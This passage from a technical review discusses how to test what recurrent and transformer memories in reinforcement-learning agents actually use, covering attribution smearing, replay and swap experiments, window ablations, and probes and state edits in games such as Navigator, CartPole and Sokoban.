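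Both papers are about partially observable problems, but the same reasoning applies to fully observable ones if the policy acts differently after different histories. For example, in fully observable Navigator with the treasure three cells to the right, an agent might go straight to it after one history but first step left after another. The frame is the same in both cases, but the agent will earn 0.94 in the first and 0.90 in the second, so an accurate estimate of its own returns has to depend on the past.

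This applies to PQN more than its name suggests. Its training targets mix returns that use different numbers of actual rewards before adding an estimate of the rest. A parameter λ sets the mixture. Wang and colleagues use λ = 0.95, which gives an average of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 actual rewards, or fewer near the end of a game. The targets therefore reflect what the agent did, including its mistakes and the 5 per cent of moves it makes at random late in training.

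Still, the argument explains only part of the smearing, because policy dependence can sustain smearing but can't start it. A Q-learning agent chooses its actions from its own value estimates. If those estimates didn't depend on history, its choices wouldn't either, and the value of its play would depend only on the current frame.

The effect must also be small in an agent that plays well, because an agent's own value can never exceed the optimal one. On easy CartPole the LRU earned 0.99 out of at most 1, so on average its value can't vary much from one history to another. This limits the size of the genuine variation but not its share of the recall density, because the density is normalized by the total gradient.

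The DQN result is further evidence against policy dependence as the main cause. Standard DQN's training targets are calculated as if the agent took the best estimated action at each following step, whatever it actually did. DQN is therefore trained to estimate the optimal value, yet smearing still appeared.

The discount-0 run removes policy dependence, because an immediate reward doesn't depend on anything the agent does later. But CartPole is a poor test, because every step with the pole upright earns the same reward in the standard game. If this version works the same way, the correct prediction is nearly constant and its gradient is close to zero for every frame, including the current one. A map with its own colour scale would then show small irregularities left over from training. BattleShip would be better because its immediate reward depends on the marks on the board.

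Policy smearing in PPO raises a different issue because action scores are not estimates of return. An optimal policy can ignore the past, but it doesn't have to. For example, if the treasure is two cells right and two cells up with no TNT nearby, six routes are equally short, and an agent could choose among them based on where it has been without reducing its return.

### Frames that repeat each other

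Consecutive frames of a game look very much alike, and training can't tell a network which of two identical pixels to use. Suppose a pixel x keeps the same value throughout a game and the correct value estimate is 2x. From the second frame onwards, these functions all give the right answer:

| Estimate | Sensitivity to the current frame | Sensitivity to the previous frame | Previous frame's share |
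|---|---|---|---|
| 2x_t | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| x_t + x_{t−1} | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2x_{t−1} | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 101x_t − 99x_{t−1} | 101 | 99 | 49.5% |

They agree on every history that can occur, so they have the same training error and lead to the same play, but their attribution maps are completely different. The gradient describes what would happen if the pixel changed in one frame and not in the next, which the game never allows. In Navigator, this would mean a treasure had moved from one cell to another between frames.

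Ordinary training doesn't favour the first row. If the weights on x_t and x_{t−1} both start at zero, gradient descent changes them by equal amounts because the two inputs are equal, and it stops at x_t + x_{t−1}. A penalty on large weights, a common way to keep a network simple, also favours this even split, because its squared weights sum to 2, compared with 4 for 2x_t.

This could happen in a real memory such as a GRU, whose gate sets the proportion of new content at each step. Suppose one entry stores a fact that stays on the screen, such as the treasure's column. Once the entry holds the right number, the old and proposed new content are the same, so the gate does not affect the blend or the estimate. Training to reduce the error therefore does not push the gate toward any particular value. If it stays at 0.1, 90 per cent of the entry's sensitivity falls on past frames. A transformer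 that spreads its attention evenly over ten frames showing the same treasure also gets the right answer, again with 90 per cent of its sensitivity on past frames.

The ambiguity remains when objects move. In Navigator, the previous frame and the last action give the cursor's current position, and in CartPole the previous frame alone gives the cart's current position. A network can read these positions from the current frame, infer them from the previous one, or do both.

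This also limits what we can conclude from the agents having finished training. Training stops changing a network once the error no longer produces updates, so any sensitivity to the past that the network had at the start can survive indefinitely if it never causes an error.

The dependence on the past is still real. The last function in the table is correct in every normal game, but a corrupted pixel in the previous frame would change its output by 99 times the size of the corruption. Smearing can therefore be harmless in ordinary play and still leave an agent vulnerable to state contamination, in which an unusual observation disturbs its later decisions.

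### When old frames help to read the current one

Even when a frame contains the full state, the network may not extract it perfectly. The convolutional layers compress the image heavily, so their estimates of an angle or a distance may be wrong. Earlier frames can help reduce the error. If four frames gave independent estimates of the same quantity, averaging them would halve the typical error and put three quarters of the attribution on the past. The benefit depends on the image changing, because the layers repeat their error when the image is identical, so averaging would help more with a swinging pole than with a treasure that never moves.

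The image can also lose information, because positions in CartPole are continuous and pixels are discrete. Suppose the game draws the cart at the nearest whole pixel and the cart moves 0.3 pixels per frame. A single frame then locates the cart only to within a pixel. But if the drawn cart has shifted since the previous frame, the real position crossed a rounding boundary during the last step, so it is known to within 0.3 pixels. The previous frame therefore adds information that the current one lacks, even though the game counts as fully observable.

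The returns on NoisyPole, a version of CartPole with random noise in its motion, suggest that old frames can be useful in this way. On the hard setting with everything visible, the memory-free network scored 0.70, while all seven networks with memory scored higher, from 0.86 for the MinGRU to 0.97 for the LRU. Their additional layers could be part of the reason, but they made no such difference without the noise. On hard CartPole, the memory-free network scored 0.95, the LRU 0.97 and the GDN 0.91. Attribution to past frames on NoisyPole is therefore not necessarily mistaken.

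### What the controls settle

The discount-0 run and the skip connection each remove one possible explanation for attribution to the past.

| Possible reason for the attribution | Discount factor of 0 | Skip connection |
|---|---|---|
| The current frame has to pass through the memory | Leaves it open | Removes it |
| The agent's own future play depends on its history | Removes it | Leaves it open |
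| Neighbouring frames repeat the same information | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
| Old frames help to read the current one | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |

The skip connection lets the network ignore the past but doesn't encourage it to, since the network can still use x_t + x_{t−1} without penalty. It also can't correct errors in reading the image, because it carries the same image features that the memory receives. Both problems remain when the network predicts an immediate reward instead of a long-term return, because repeated pixels are still interchangeable and a better reading of the state still improves the prediction.

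A more direct test of mistaken credit would be to compare histories that end in the same frame. In fully observable Navigator, the agent could reach a cell by moving right, up and right, or up, right and right. Both routes have the same final frame, last action and number of moves, so their optimal values are equal. If the value estimates differ, the memory is the cause, and at least one estimate is wrong about the optimal value. Letting the agent continue after each route then shows whether its own returns also differ, which would point to policy dependence. If the estimates agree over many such pairs, the sensitivity to old frames has little effect on normal play, even if the attribution map highlights those frames strongly.

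Both histories in this test can occur, so repeated pixels can't explain a difference between them. A designer could also separate the explanations by training the agent with a patch on the screen that changes colour at random at every step and has no effect on the game. The patch's old colours would carry no information about the present, so any reliance on them would add to the network's error. If a fully trained agent were still sensitive to them, the case for a fault in learning would be much stronger.

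### Why the partially observable twin is harder to judge

When the game hides information, the optimal value depends on the past, so we can no longer predict that attributions to every earlier frame should be blank. In Skittles, an agent may see a falling block in three frames, any one of which is enough to locate it. The network could rely on the first, the last, or all three equally, and each would produce a different attribution map with the same value estimates. BattleShip has the same ambiguity whenever the cursor returns to a cell and the mark appears again.

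Some predictions still hold when the game is partially observable. In Navigator, an optimal agent then needs only the first frame and the current one, so attribution to the frames between them raises the same questions as smearing in the fully observable game. But no rule sets how to divide the sensitivity between the first frame and the current one, since that depends on the values of different boards and on how the network encodes them. An agent with an imperfect memory may also do better by using frames that a perfect one could ignore. For example, if it has a poor record of where it fired in BattleShip, remembering a second look at an old mark can help.

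### The limits of the finding

Wang and colleagues do not prove a link between smearing and the lower returns of networks with memory on fully observable games, and the LRU is a reason for caution. Its maps are among the main examples of smearing, yet its average Memory Bias, the effect of adding memory where the game doesn't need it, is only about −0.01. If smearing does reduce returns, it must do so much more in some networks than in others, or only in certain games.

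They also did not test world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, or language models. The discount-0 network resembles the part of a world model that predicts rewards. A full world model also has to predict the next observation, which gives it many more targets to fit, but where successive frames repeat each other, there would be the same ambiguity about which frame to use.

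## Test a hotspot by changing the past

A hotspot on an attribution map implies that slightly changing that part of the old frame would change the current value estimates. Researchers can test this by changing the frame and running the network again. They can also make changes too large for a gradient to describe, such as moving the treasure to another cell.

### Replay the recorded game

As with an attribution map, the later frames and actions have to stay fixed. Otherwise, noise in the fifth frame of CartPole might make the agent push left instead of right, and a change in the estimates fifty steps later might only reflect where the cart ended up.

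To isolate the memory, record a game, replace one frame o_t, and feed the network everything else exactly as it was, including the previous actions. The effect on action a at step n is

ΔQ(a) = Q(ŝ′_n, a) − Q(ŝ_n, a)

where ŝ′_n is the summary after the change. If the policy draws random numbers, both runs need the same ones. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, found that a new random seed altered a physical robot's actions about nine times as much as a swap of its memory did. Once the replay has shown an effect, the researcher can let the agent play on from step n to see whether the change costs it any reward.

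The available changes range from crude to precise.

| Change | What stays the same | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Add noise to one past frame | All other frames and all actions | The noisy image resembles nothing in the game |
| Shuffle early frames | Each image, and all later frames | The new order may be impossible |
| Keep only the last m frames | The recent frames | Many facts disappear at once |
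| Clear or freeze the recurrent state | The current frame | The network may never have met such a state in training |
| Swap one remembered fact | Everything except that fact | Both versions of the past must fit the same later frames |

### Noise in one frame

Wang and colleagues tested whether value smearing at least makes agents robust, since one bad frame should matter little if sensitivity is spread over many old frames. They recorded games played by trained agents, added noise to a single frame and measured the change in the mean-centred Q values, which leave out any shift common to all five actions.

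In agents with an LRU, noise in one past frame changed both the relative values and the greedy action, which is the one with the highest estimate. In CartPole, the noise could still change the selected action 50 and 100 steps later. Wang and colleagues also found this effect, called state contamination, in a DQN agent with a linear transformer and in PPO agents with an LRU and a GRU, where the noise changed the action probabilities.

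The LRU's fixed update may explain why a disturbance can last so long. A component that keeps 0.99 of its content at each step retains 61 per cent of the disturbance after 50 steps and 37 per cent after 100. In a single LRU layer, later observations cannot speed up this decay. A GRU can overwrite a corrupted entry by opening its gate, though it has to learn when to do so.

The harm from this contamination is less clear. When the pole is nearly upright, pushing left and pushing right have almost the same value, so a tiny disturbance can reverse the agent's preference with almost no loss of return. Wang and colleagues write that one unusual observation "can be disastrous for the policy", but they plot changed preferences only in particular cases and don't report how often the action changed or how much return the agents lost.

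A lasting effect isn't always a fault. In partially observable CartPole, for example, a misread arrow should affect the agent's estimates for the rest of the game. A lasting effect is stronger evidence of a fault in fully observable games, where the old frame is irrelevant.

Some memories also recover after being disturbed. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes a related test in mazes and in Procgen, a collection of randomly generated video games. The test disturbs the recurrent state itself, once the state has settled into a repeating cycle. In two of the games, Bossfight and Bigfish, the state could take a long time to approach a stable pattern again.

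### Shuffled frames

Testing with noise doesn't show which part of the network is at fault. The noise affects later value estimates only through the memory, but the convolutional layers may have turned the noisy image into extreme features that any memory would handle poorly.

Wang and colleagues therefore shuffled the first few observations of each recorded game. Every image was now an ordinary one, so the problem could not come from the image processing. The relative values and preferred actions still changed in BattleShip and MineSweeper with an LRU, and in CartPole with a transformer. The transformer result shows that the problem is not limited to recurrent networks.

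Whether an agent should react to a shuffle depends on the game. In AutoEncode, the agent has to remember the order of the cards, but in partially observable CartPole, the velocities have the same sum in any order if the first frame stays in place. A shuffle is most informative when the order shouldn't matter, although even then the agent sees a sequence that could not occur, such as a cursor jumping across the board.

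### Shortening the history

A *window ablation* tests how much recent history an agent needs. At every step, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues rebuilt the agent's recurrent state from only the last m observations, with m set to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. The required window is known for the Copy tasks, because copying from k steps back takes k + 1 observations.

| Task | Observations needed | Best window, LEM | Best window, GRU | Best window, LSTM | Best window, LinOSS |
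|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Copy-3 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Copy-5 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Copy-10 | 11 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The best window always contained the necessary observation, and in 12 of the 16 cases it was the shortest tested window that did. These windows were much closer to the true lags than the Temporal Range values, such as 8.4 steps for the GRU on Copy-1.

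But longer windows sometimes made the agents worse. On Copy-10, LinOSS had a normalised score of 1.00 with a window of 16 observations but averaged 0.276 over all seven windows. Its scores with windows of 32 and 64 therefore can't have averaged more than 0.47. Those windows contain everything in the window of 16, so missing information can't explain the drop.

A second experiment has the same problem. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured Temporal Range on small LEM agents and used it to choose window lengths for larger ones. They set the full window to the range plus one, rounded up, and also tried half that length.

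| Task | Continuous memory | Full window | Half window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Stateless CartPole | 0.474 | 0.953 (14 observations) | 0.637 (7 observations) |
| Copy-3 | 0.934 | 0.970 (14 observations) | 0.838 (7 observations) |
| Copy-10 | 0.561 | 0.979 (18 observations) | 0.052 (9 observations) |

They conclude that Temporal Range identifies enough context and that half as much is too little. The collapse on Copy-10 fits this, since a window of nine observations can't include one from ten steps ago. But the half window for Copy-3 holds more than the four observations the task needs, and the score still fell. On noisy CartPole, even the half window beat continuous memory.

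Discarding old observations should not double an agent's score if the agent was making good use of them. Errors may have built up in the recurrent state and been removed when it was rebuilt, which would be contamination without any artificial noise. The difference may also come from the test conditions, since the continuous scores are final training performance and PPO picks its actions partly at random during training. Running the same agents with continuous memory under the test conditions would help separate these explanations. Until then, the scores show that the windows were sufficient for good play, but they don't establish that the agents had been using that much history.

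### Clearing and freezing the memory

A researcher can also stop the memory from holding or receiving certain information, instead of shortening the history. *MemJev* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with a robot system trained on demonstrations rather than rewards. A vision-language model chooses the robot's next step, and a separate controller with no memory carries it out. The model receives the last eight frames directly, but anything older can reach it only through a fixed-size recurrent state.

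They tested it on 16 simulated tasks in four groups. Counting tasks require the robot to track how often it has done something. Permanence tasks involve hidden objects, Reference tasks require it to identify an object from earlier events, and Imitation tasks require it to copy a demonstrated movement. Many tasks begin with a video the robot has to remember.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The first five rows use the same network weights. The last row is for a separate model trained from the start with only eight frames.

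| Condition | All tasks | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 57.3 | 67.0 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 47.5 |
| Cleared and rebuilt from eight frames at each decision | 26.8 | 16.0 | 39.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Frozen after the video | 39.5 | 13.0 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| Video kept out of memory | 33.9 | 68.5 | 21.5 | 35.0 | 10.5 |
| State taken from another episode | 36.6 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 | 31.5 |
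| Trained without memory | 38.2 | 41.5 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 35.0 |

Counting collapsed when the memory was frozen and stopped recording the robot's own actions, but imitation hardly changed when the memory was frozen after the video. Keeping the video out of the memory reduced imitation to 10.5 per cent and didn't affect counting, because the counting tasks have no video. A general disturbance of the network would be unlikely to produce this pattern, which indicates that the memory held information about both the video and the robot's actions, and that the robot used each when the task required it.

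Park and colleagues also checked individual decisions in the nine tasks whose evidence appears in the opening video. While the end of the video was within the last eight frames, the system chose the right step at least 94 per cent of the time with either a working or a frozen memory. Between 51 and 65 seconds after the video, it was right in 70.6 per cent of decisions with a working memory, 50.6 per cent with a frozen one and 30.6 per cent with a cleared one. The gap between working and frozen memory suggests the later decisions depended on the robot's own progress as well as the video.

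### When the network reacts to the test itself

Clearing a memory removes information, but it can also put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Performance may fall for either reason.

*DRAM* (2026) adds a recurrent memory to a robot policy and tests it on LIBERO-10, a set of ten manipulation tasks. The original policy succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time without this memory, so the tasks hardly need it. Adding the memory raised success to 99.0 per cent, but resetting it every 8, 32 or 128 frames cut success to between 73 and 76 per cent, far below the original policy. Most of that drop must come from the interruption rather than the lost information, since the memory had raised success by only three points. The paper warns against treating the reset interval as a measure of how far back the memory reaches.

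Comparison with a network trained without memory roughly separates the effect of losing information from the effect of putting the network in an unfamiliar state. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, clearing the memory lowered performance by 30.5 points. The model trained without memory was 19.1 points below the full one, which estimates the loss from missing information. The remaining 11.4 points estimate the harm from the unfamiliar state. On Counting tasks that harm was 25.5 points, about half the total loss, while on Permanence tasks there was none. The split is approximate because a network trained without memory may find other ways to solve a task.

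Hiding the memory from the rest of the network can cause the same problem. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) tests an agent that carries a short summary of its past. In one test, the agent kept the summary but could no longer use it to choose actions. It then did as well as an agent trained without the summary on a key-and-door task, but worse on a CountRecall task. It had learned to rely on the summary and didn't fall back on the simpler strategy that the other agent had learned.

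Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar input also affected their CartPole results. Some agents performed worse when they could use only the current observation, even though it is nearly sufficient for the task. The GRU got the maximum score with every window, so the drop came from what the other networks had learned rather than from the task.

Replacing a frame with noise has the same problem. If the value estimates change a lot, the agent may have relied on what the frame showed, or the network may just respond badly to noise. Replacing the frame with a real one from another game is a better test, and changing only one fact in the frame is better still.

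### Swapping one fact

A swap test compares two possible pasts that end in the same current observation but require different actions. If the agent's action changes to match the past it was given, the agent is using its memory of that past.

Zhang and colleagues built such tests for robots. In one, there are two trays, and a robot takes a block out of one of them and later has to put it back where it was. When it chooses, both trays are empty and it senses the same things whichever tray the block came from, so it must rely on memory to identify the right one. Changing the memory changed the robot's actions in all 64 pairs of histories. The robot chose the right tray 73 per cent of the time, but it was correct in both directions under all three random seeds for only 20 of the pairs.

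At a later decision in another task, the swap changed the robot's actions in all 24 pairs but never changed which tray it headed for. Measuring only whether the actions changed would have given this memory a perfect score, so the test should check whether they changed in the direction the remembered fact requires.

Two of their controls are useful in other experiments. The first varied an irrelevant part of the past by having the robot take one of two detours. It chose correctly 75.3 per cent of the time after one detour and 75.7 per cent after the other. The second replaced the robot's history with a copy of its own, to check that the replacement itself did not impair performance. The two robot policies then succeeded in 48 and 47 of 48 runs. When they received the opposite history, both went to the wrong target in all 48 runs.

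The timing of the measurement also matters, because a memory can affect an agent's later actions without visibly changing its next one. When Zhang and colleagues made the swap early in the task, the robot's next few actions did not show which target it would choose, yet all 24 runs under each history later went to the target that history indicated.

A memory can also hold a fact that the agent ignores. In *T4CT*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed a robot a red cube, hid it, and asked the robot to pick the matching cube. They then replaced its memory with one formed from a different colour. A policy trained the standard way followed the new colour in 2 of 9 runs, and one trained with a modified method followed it in all 9. They suggest that standard training gave the network a noisy copy of the correct action, which often revealed the right cube, so the network had little need to use its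 memory. In a simulated version with five cubes, that copy predicted the choice with 81 per cent accuracy at a medium noise level, against 20 per cent by chance.

### A proposed swap for Navigator

Partially observable Navigator suits a swap because the treasure appears only in the first frame. The following test is a proposal, not a published experiment.

1. Choose a board with the treasure four rows above the cursor and three columns to its right. Make a second board with the treasure three columns to the left and everything else the same.
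2. Move the cursor up four times. Check that this path is free of TNT and that the TNT doesn't block the shortest routes on either board.
3. Feed the first board's opening frame to the trained network, followed by the four later frames and the actions. Record the value estimates at the end.
4. Repeat with the second board's opening frame. The later frames show only the cursor, so they are valid for both boards.
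5. Compare the estimate for stepping right with the estimate for stepping left.

The path matters because if the agent had already started moving right towards the treasure, its own moves would indicate where the treasure was, even if it had forgotten the first frame. When the cubes appeared in Na and colleagues' five-cube task, a simple classifier could not predict from the current input which cube the robot would choose. Two frames later, it was right 97 per cent of the time. Moving straight up avoids this problem because it is equally sensible on both boards.

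The treasure is now three cells from the cursor, as in the first Navigator example, so with the same rewards an ideal agent would produce these values:

| Opening frame | Step right | Step left | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure on the right | 0.94 | 0.90 | +0.04 |
| Treasure on the left | 0.90 | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| Treasure on the right, distant TNT moved | 0.94 | 0.90 | +0.04 |

The last row is the control. Moving a block of TNT that lies far from any useful route changes about as much of the image as moving the treasure, but it should not affect the values. If both swaps change the estimates by similar amounts, the network is sensitive to the first frame in general, and the test gives no evidence that it uses the treasure's position. As another check, replaying the original frame should reproduce the original estimates.

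The two directions have to be scored together, as the share of pairs in which the agent's preference is right on both boards. An agent that has forgotten the treasure gives the same estimates on both boards, so if it prefers one side, it is right on one board and wrong on the other. It would score 50 per cent if the boards were scored separately, but it scores zero on pairs.

The predicted difference is small, and Wang and colleagues' LRU agents averaged only 0.32 to 0.44 on partially observable Navigator, so errors in their value estimates could easily hide it. A researcher would need many pairs of boards, chosen before looking at the results. TNT should produce a larger difference. If one opening frame shows TNT immediately to the right of the cursor's final position and the other doesn't, the value of stepping right should be strongly negative with the TNT and about 0.9 without it. An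 agent might remember the TNT but not the treasure, so both are worth testing.

### Compare the result with the map

The replay should closely match the gradient's prediction for a slight change in brightness, but the two can differ for a swap because the change is large.

If the first frame has a hotspot at the treasure and the swap reverses the agent's preference, the two methods support each other. The map shows where the estimate is sensitive, and the swap shows that the agent uses what was there. This conclusion applies only to the step and kind of board tested, since the agent may use the treasure's position at step 4 but have forgotten it by step 20.

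A bright hotspot can also fail the swap test if the estimates respond to small changes in brightness unrelated to the treasure's position, or if they all rise or fall together. In games where several frames show the same fact, changing only one may have little effect because the others still show it, or a large effect because the frames now disagree. In these games, the researcher should change every frame that shows the fact.

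Saturation would produce the reverse conflict, in which the map is dark but the swap changes the agent's choice. The swap is then the better evidence, because it directly tests how changing the past observation affects the agent. A fair test of a map therefore includes swaps in dark regions as well as bright ones. If swaps in dark regions affect the agent as often as swaps in bright ones, the map is a poor guide to what the agent uses.

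When neither method finds an effect, the agent may have forgotten the fact or may be holding it for a later decision. Repeating the swap at several steps, and letting the agent play on each time, can reveal a later use. If the agent never acts on the fact, this test can't show whether it is still in the recurrent state.

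## Look inside the memory itself

An attribution map links pixels to value estimates and skips everything in between. It can show that the first frame of Navigator affects the estimate for stepping right, but not which numbers in the recurrent state hold the treasure's position, or in what form. For a linear memory this is easy to prove. Let h_t = W_A h_{t−1} + W_B x_t, let the value estimates be R h_t, and pick any invertible matrix M. Replace W_A with M W_A M⁻¹, W_B with M W_B and R with R M⁻¹. Every state h_t becomes M h_t, but the value estimates stay the same, and so do the gradients:

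R M⁻¹ (M W_A M⁻¹)ᵏ M W_B = R W_Aᵏ W_B

One network might keep the treasure's column in a single entry while the other spreads it over all 512, and their maps would be identical.

To find where a network holds a fact, researchers have to work with its state directly, and a simple way to start is to copy part of the state from one run to another. *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) reports such a test on RWKV-7, a recurrent sequence model that used a cue to decide which records to keep. Copying the first layer's state from a run with the cue into a run without it restored the recall that the cue had made possible, while copying the states of layers 2 to 4 had no effect.

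### Train a probe

A probe can show what the state contains. For the treasure's column in partially observable Navigator, the procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the trained agent and let it play several thousand boards. Save its recurrent state at a few chosen steps, along with the treasure's true column.
2. Set aside whole boards for testing. Neighbouring states of one game are very similar, so a probe that trains on step 9 can do well on step 10 just by recognising the game.
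3. Train a linear classifier on the remaining boards. It computes a score w_c · h + b_c for each column c and picks the highest.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test boards and correct for guessing.
5. Repeat with an untrained copy of the network, and with a probe that receives only the current frame.

For the fourth step, Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, uses the share of the possible improvement that the probe achieves:

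recovery = (accuracy − m) / (1 − m)

Here m is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. With eight equally likely columns, m is 0.125, so an accuracy of 0.65 gives a recovery of 0.6.

The current-frame control matters because the agent's own moves can reveal where the treasure is, as in the swap test. The whole route reveals more than the cursor's current position, so a stricter control trains a small recurrent network to predict the column from all the actions and every frame after the first. Another option is to collect the states during random play, as Allchin did in one check, so that the route reveals nothing about the treasure's location.

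Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar control in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. Their recurrent network keeps 32 numbers per layer for each square of the board. A probe with only 160 weights used these numbers to predict whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 games from separate levels. Probes that read the network's state did far better than probes that read the board. The method is the same as for memory, although Sokoban is fully observable, so the probes decoded the agent's plans rather than facts it had to remember.

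A probe can also succeed by reading something that merely correlates with its target. The earlier paper *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that some probes could predict the value of a position, but adds that they were probably counting the squares the agent was going to step on, which almost determines the value. A Navigator probe for the treasure's distance might likewise be reading the value estimate.

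Probing at several layers and delays shows how a memory develops. In *ELMUR* (2025), an agent sees a colour and must later choose the matching cube. After one update, probes could decode the colour from the first layer of the agent's external memory. Ten steps in, when the agent had to choose, the probes were perfect on the first three layers and nearly perfect on the last. *ALER* (2026) describes a variation for corridors of 50 steps, which fits a new probe at each of several positions and applies the probe from the first position to all the others. If the new probes work and the first one fails at later positions, the memory still holds the cue but represents it differently.

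### Beliefs in the recurrent state

In 2022, Lambrechts and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the recurrent states of five kinds of network and the correct belief, which covers everything an agent should know about the hidden state rather than one fact. In a T-Maze with a corridor of 50 steps, information and return rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82. No network with less than 5 bits achieved the best possible return. Under an optimal policy, the agent visits 102 states equally often, so the mutual information could be at most log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. In four other versions of the T-Maze and a hill-climbing task, the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.60.

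The total can be high even when the network has forgotten the most important information. The treasure's location accounts for one bit, and the agent's position in the maze accounts for the other 5.67. A network that tracked its position perfectly but forgot the treasure's location would therefore exceed the 5-bit threshold and still have to guess at the junction. A separate probe for the treasure's location would detect this failure.

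*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) explains how a linear memory such as the LRU can track beliefs by working with logarithms, which turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. Suppose a treasure is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the agent receives hints that are correct 80 per cent of the time. Each hint for the right adds log 4, or 1.39, to the log-odds of "right", and each hint for the left adds −1.39, so a memory that only adds can keep the total exactly. After two hints for the right and one for the left, the total is 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8.

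The same approach works when the hidden state moves in a predictable way. If every state leads to exactly one next state, and no two lead to the same one, the update is

w_k = P w_{k−1} + log L(y_k)

The matrix P rearranges the entries to follow the movement, and L(y_k) lists the probability of the new observation in each state. Exponentiating w_k and dividing by the sum gives the exact belief. If the agent's actions affect how the hidden state moves, P has to change with the action, but the LRU's matrix is fixed. This isn't a problem in Navigator, where the actions move only the cursor, which is visible.

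When the hidden state occasionally jumps at random, old evidence becomes unreliable. Zhao and colleagues then let the memory fade:

w_k = (1 − δ) P w_{k−1} + δ log L(y_k)

If the random part of the movement has size ε, the rate at which this memory gives the wrong state shrinks like ε log(1/ε) as ε approaches zero. The best nonlinear method does no better in that limit. When the movement is more predictable, δ should be smaller, which makes the memory longer.

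These results show what a linear memory can hold, but they don't show what training will produce. The construction also needs one number for each possible state. An eight-by-eight board with a treasure and five blocks of TNT has about 450 million arrangements, so a real agent has to store the objects more compactly. The theory does support using a linear classifier as the probe, because the classifier's scores act as log-probabilities.

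### Change what the probe found

A network may hold a fact without using it, so the next step is to edit the state. Suppose a probe gives the score s = w · h + b, which is positive when the treasure is on the right and negative when it is on the left. The smallest edit that reverses the score is

h′ = h − 2 (s / (w · w)) w

The researcher replaces h with h′, feeds in the next frame and compares the value estimates for stepping right and left. If the agent uses this direction in h, its preference should reverse. An edit of the same size in a random direction shows how much the network reacts to any disturbance.

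An accurate probe can still produce a useless edit. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace this to how ordinary least squares chooses the weights. If we describe the state by uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight on each direction is

weight = covariance with the fact / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights, zero in ordinary least squares. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the treasure's position, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10. The probe then points almost entirely along a direction that barely varies, and which the network may ignore. Setting λ/n to 0.01 changes the weights to about 0.50 and 0.10.

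Emneby and colleagues saw this in two transformers. In a small network that tracked beliefs about a three-state process, the unpenalised probe decoded the belief more accurately than the penalised one, but after edits along the unpenalised probe's directions, the network's predictions were about 110 times further from the correct ones. In the language model Llama-2-7B, editing a person's birth year with the unpenalised probe had no effect, while editing it with the penalised probe roughly halved the error. They recommend choosing the penalty that makes the edits work best. It is then safest to report the result on fresh examples, because this choice favours edits that happened to work on the first set.

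Allchin combined probes and edits in reinforcement learning, using tasks whose hidden state is always known. The agent sees a string of symbols, chooses about half of them, and earns a reward only if the string ends in an acceptable state. In one task, the string must contain an even number of 1s. A GRU trained directly to report the state did so perfectly, which shows that the network had enough capacity. GRUs trained on reward alone often failed to learn the state. Average recovery of the state was below 0.5 in 106 of 153 randomly generated tasks, and the agents still achieved at least 85 per cent of the best possible success rate in only two of those 106.

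Even a decodable state did not always affect the agent's choices. In a task where the string had to end in 101, Allchin edited the state of five trained agents along the decoded direction. The edits produced the expected action in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for edits in random directions. Two agents were no more responsive to the decoded direction than to a random one. They may not have used the information, or may have used it in a direction that the probe missed. In seven agents with extra training to predict the state, the edits worked 32 to 68 per cent of the time.

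Bush and colleagues had more success in Sokoban. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then used the probe's directions to make the agent plan the long route. The table shows how often it solved the level that way, in per cent.

| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
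| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random results varied greatly, with standard deviations of up to 38 points, so a single random direction would be a poor control.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of a similar Sokoban network and identified 59 that hold the future paths of the agent and the boxes. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. The reduction was 41.3 per cent when they did the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels, and 10.5 per cent for the 37 channels that don't hold paths. Edits to the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next action as intended 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for edits based on earlier probes.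 When an edit based on a probe has little effect, the reason may therefore be that the probe is poor.

The maze study in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* did the same for a memory of the surroundings. A GRU agent saw only the nine squares around it and typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route. Giving it the recurrent state of an agent that had already settled cut this to about 50. When the researchers randomised everything in that state except the directions that correlated most with the agents' routes, the agent still needed about 50 steps. When they randomised only those directions, it needed about 250 again, so the useful information was concentrated in a small part of the state.

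### Freeze the recurrence at random

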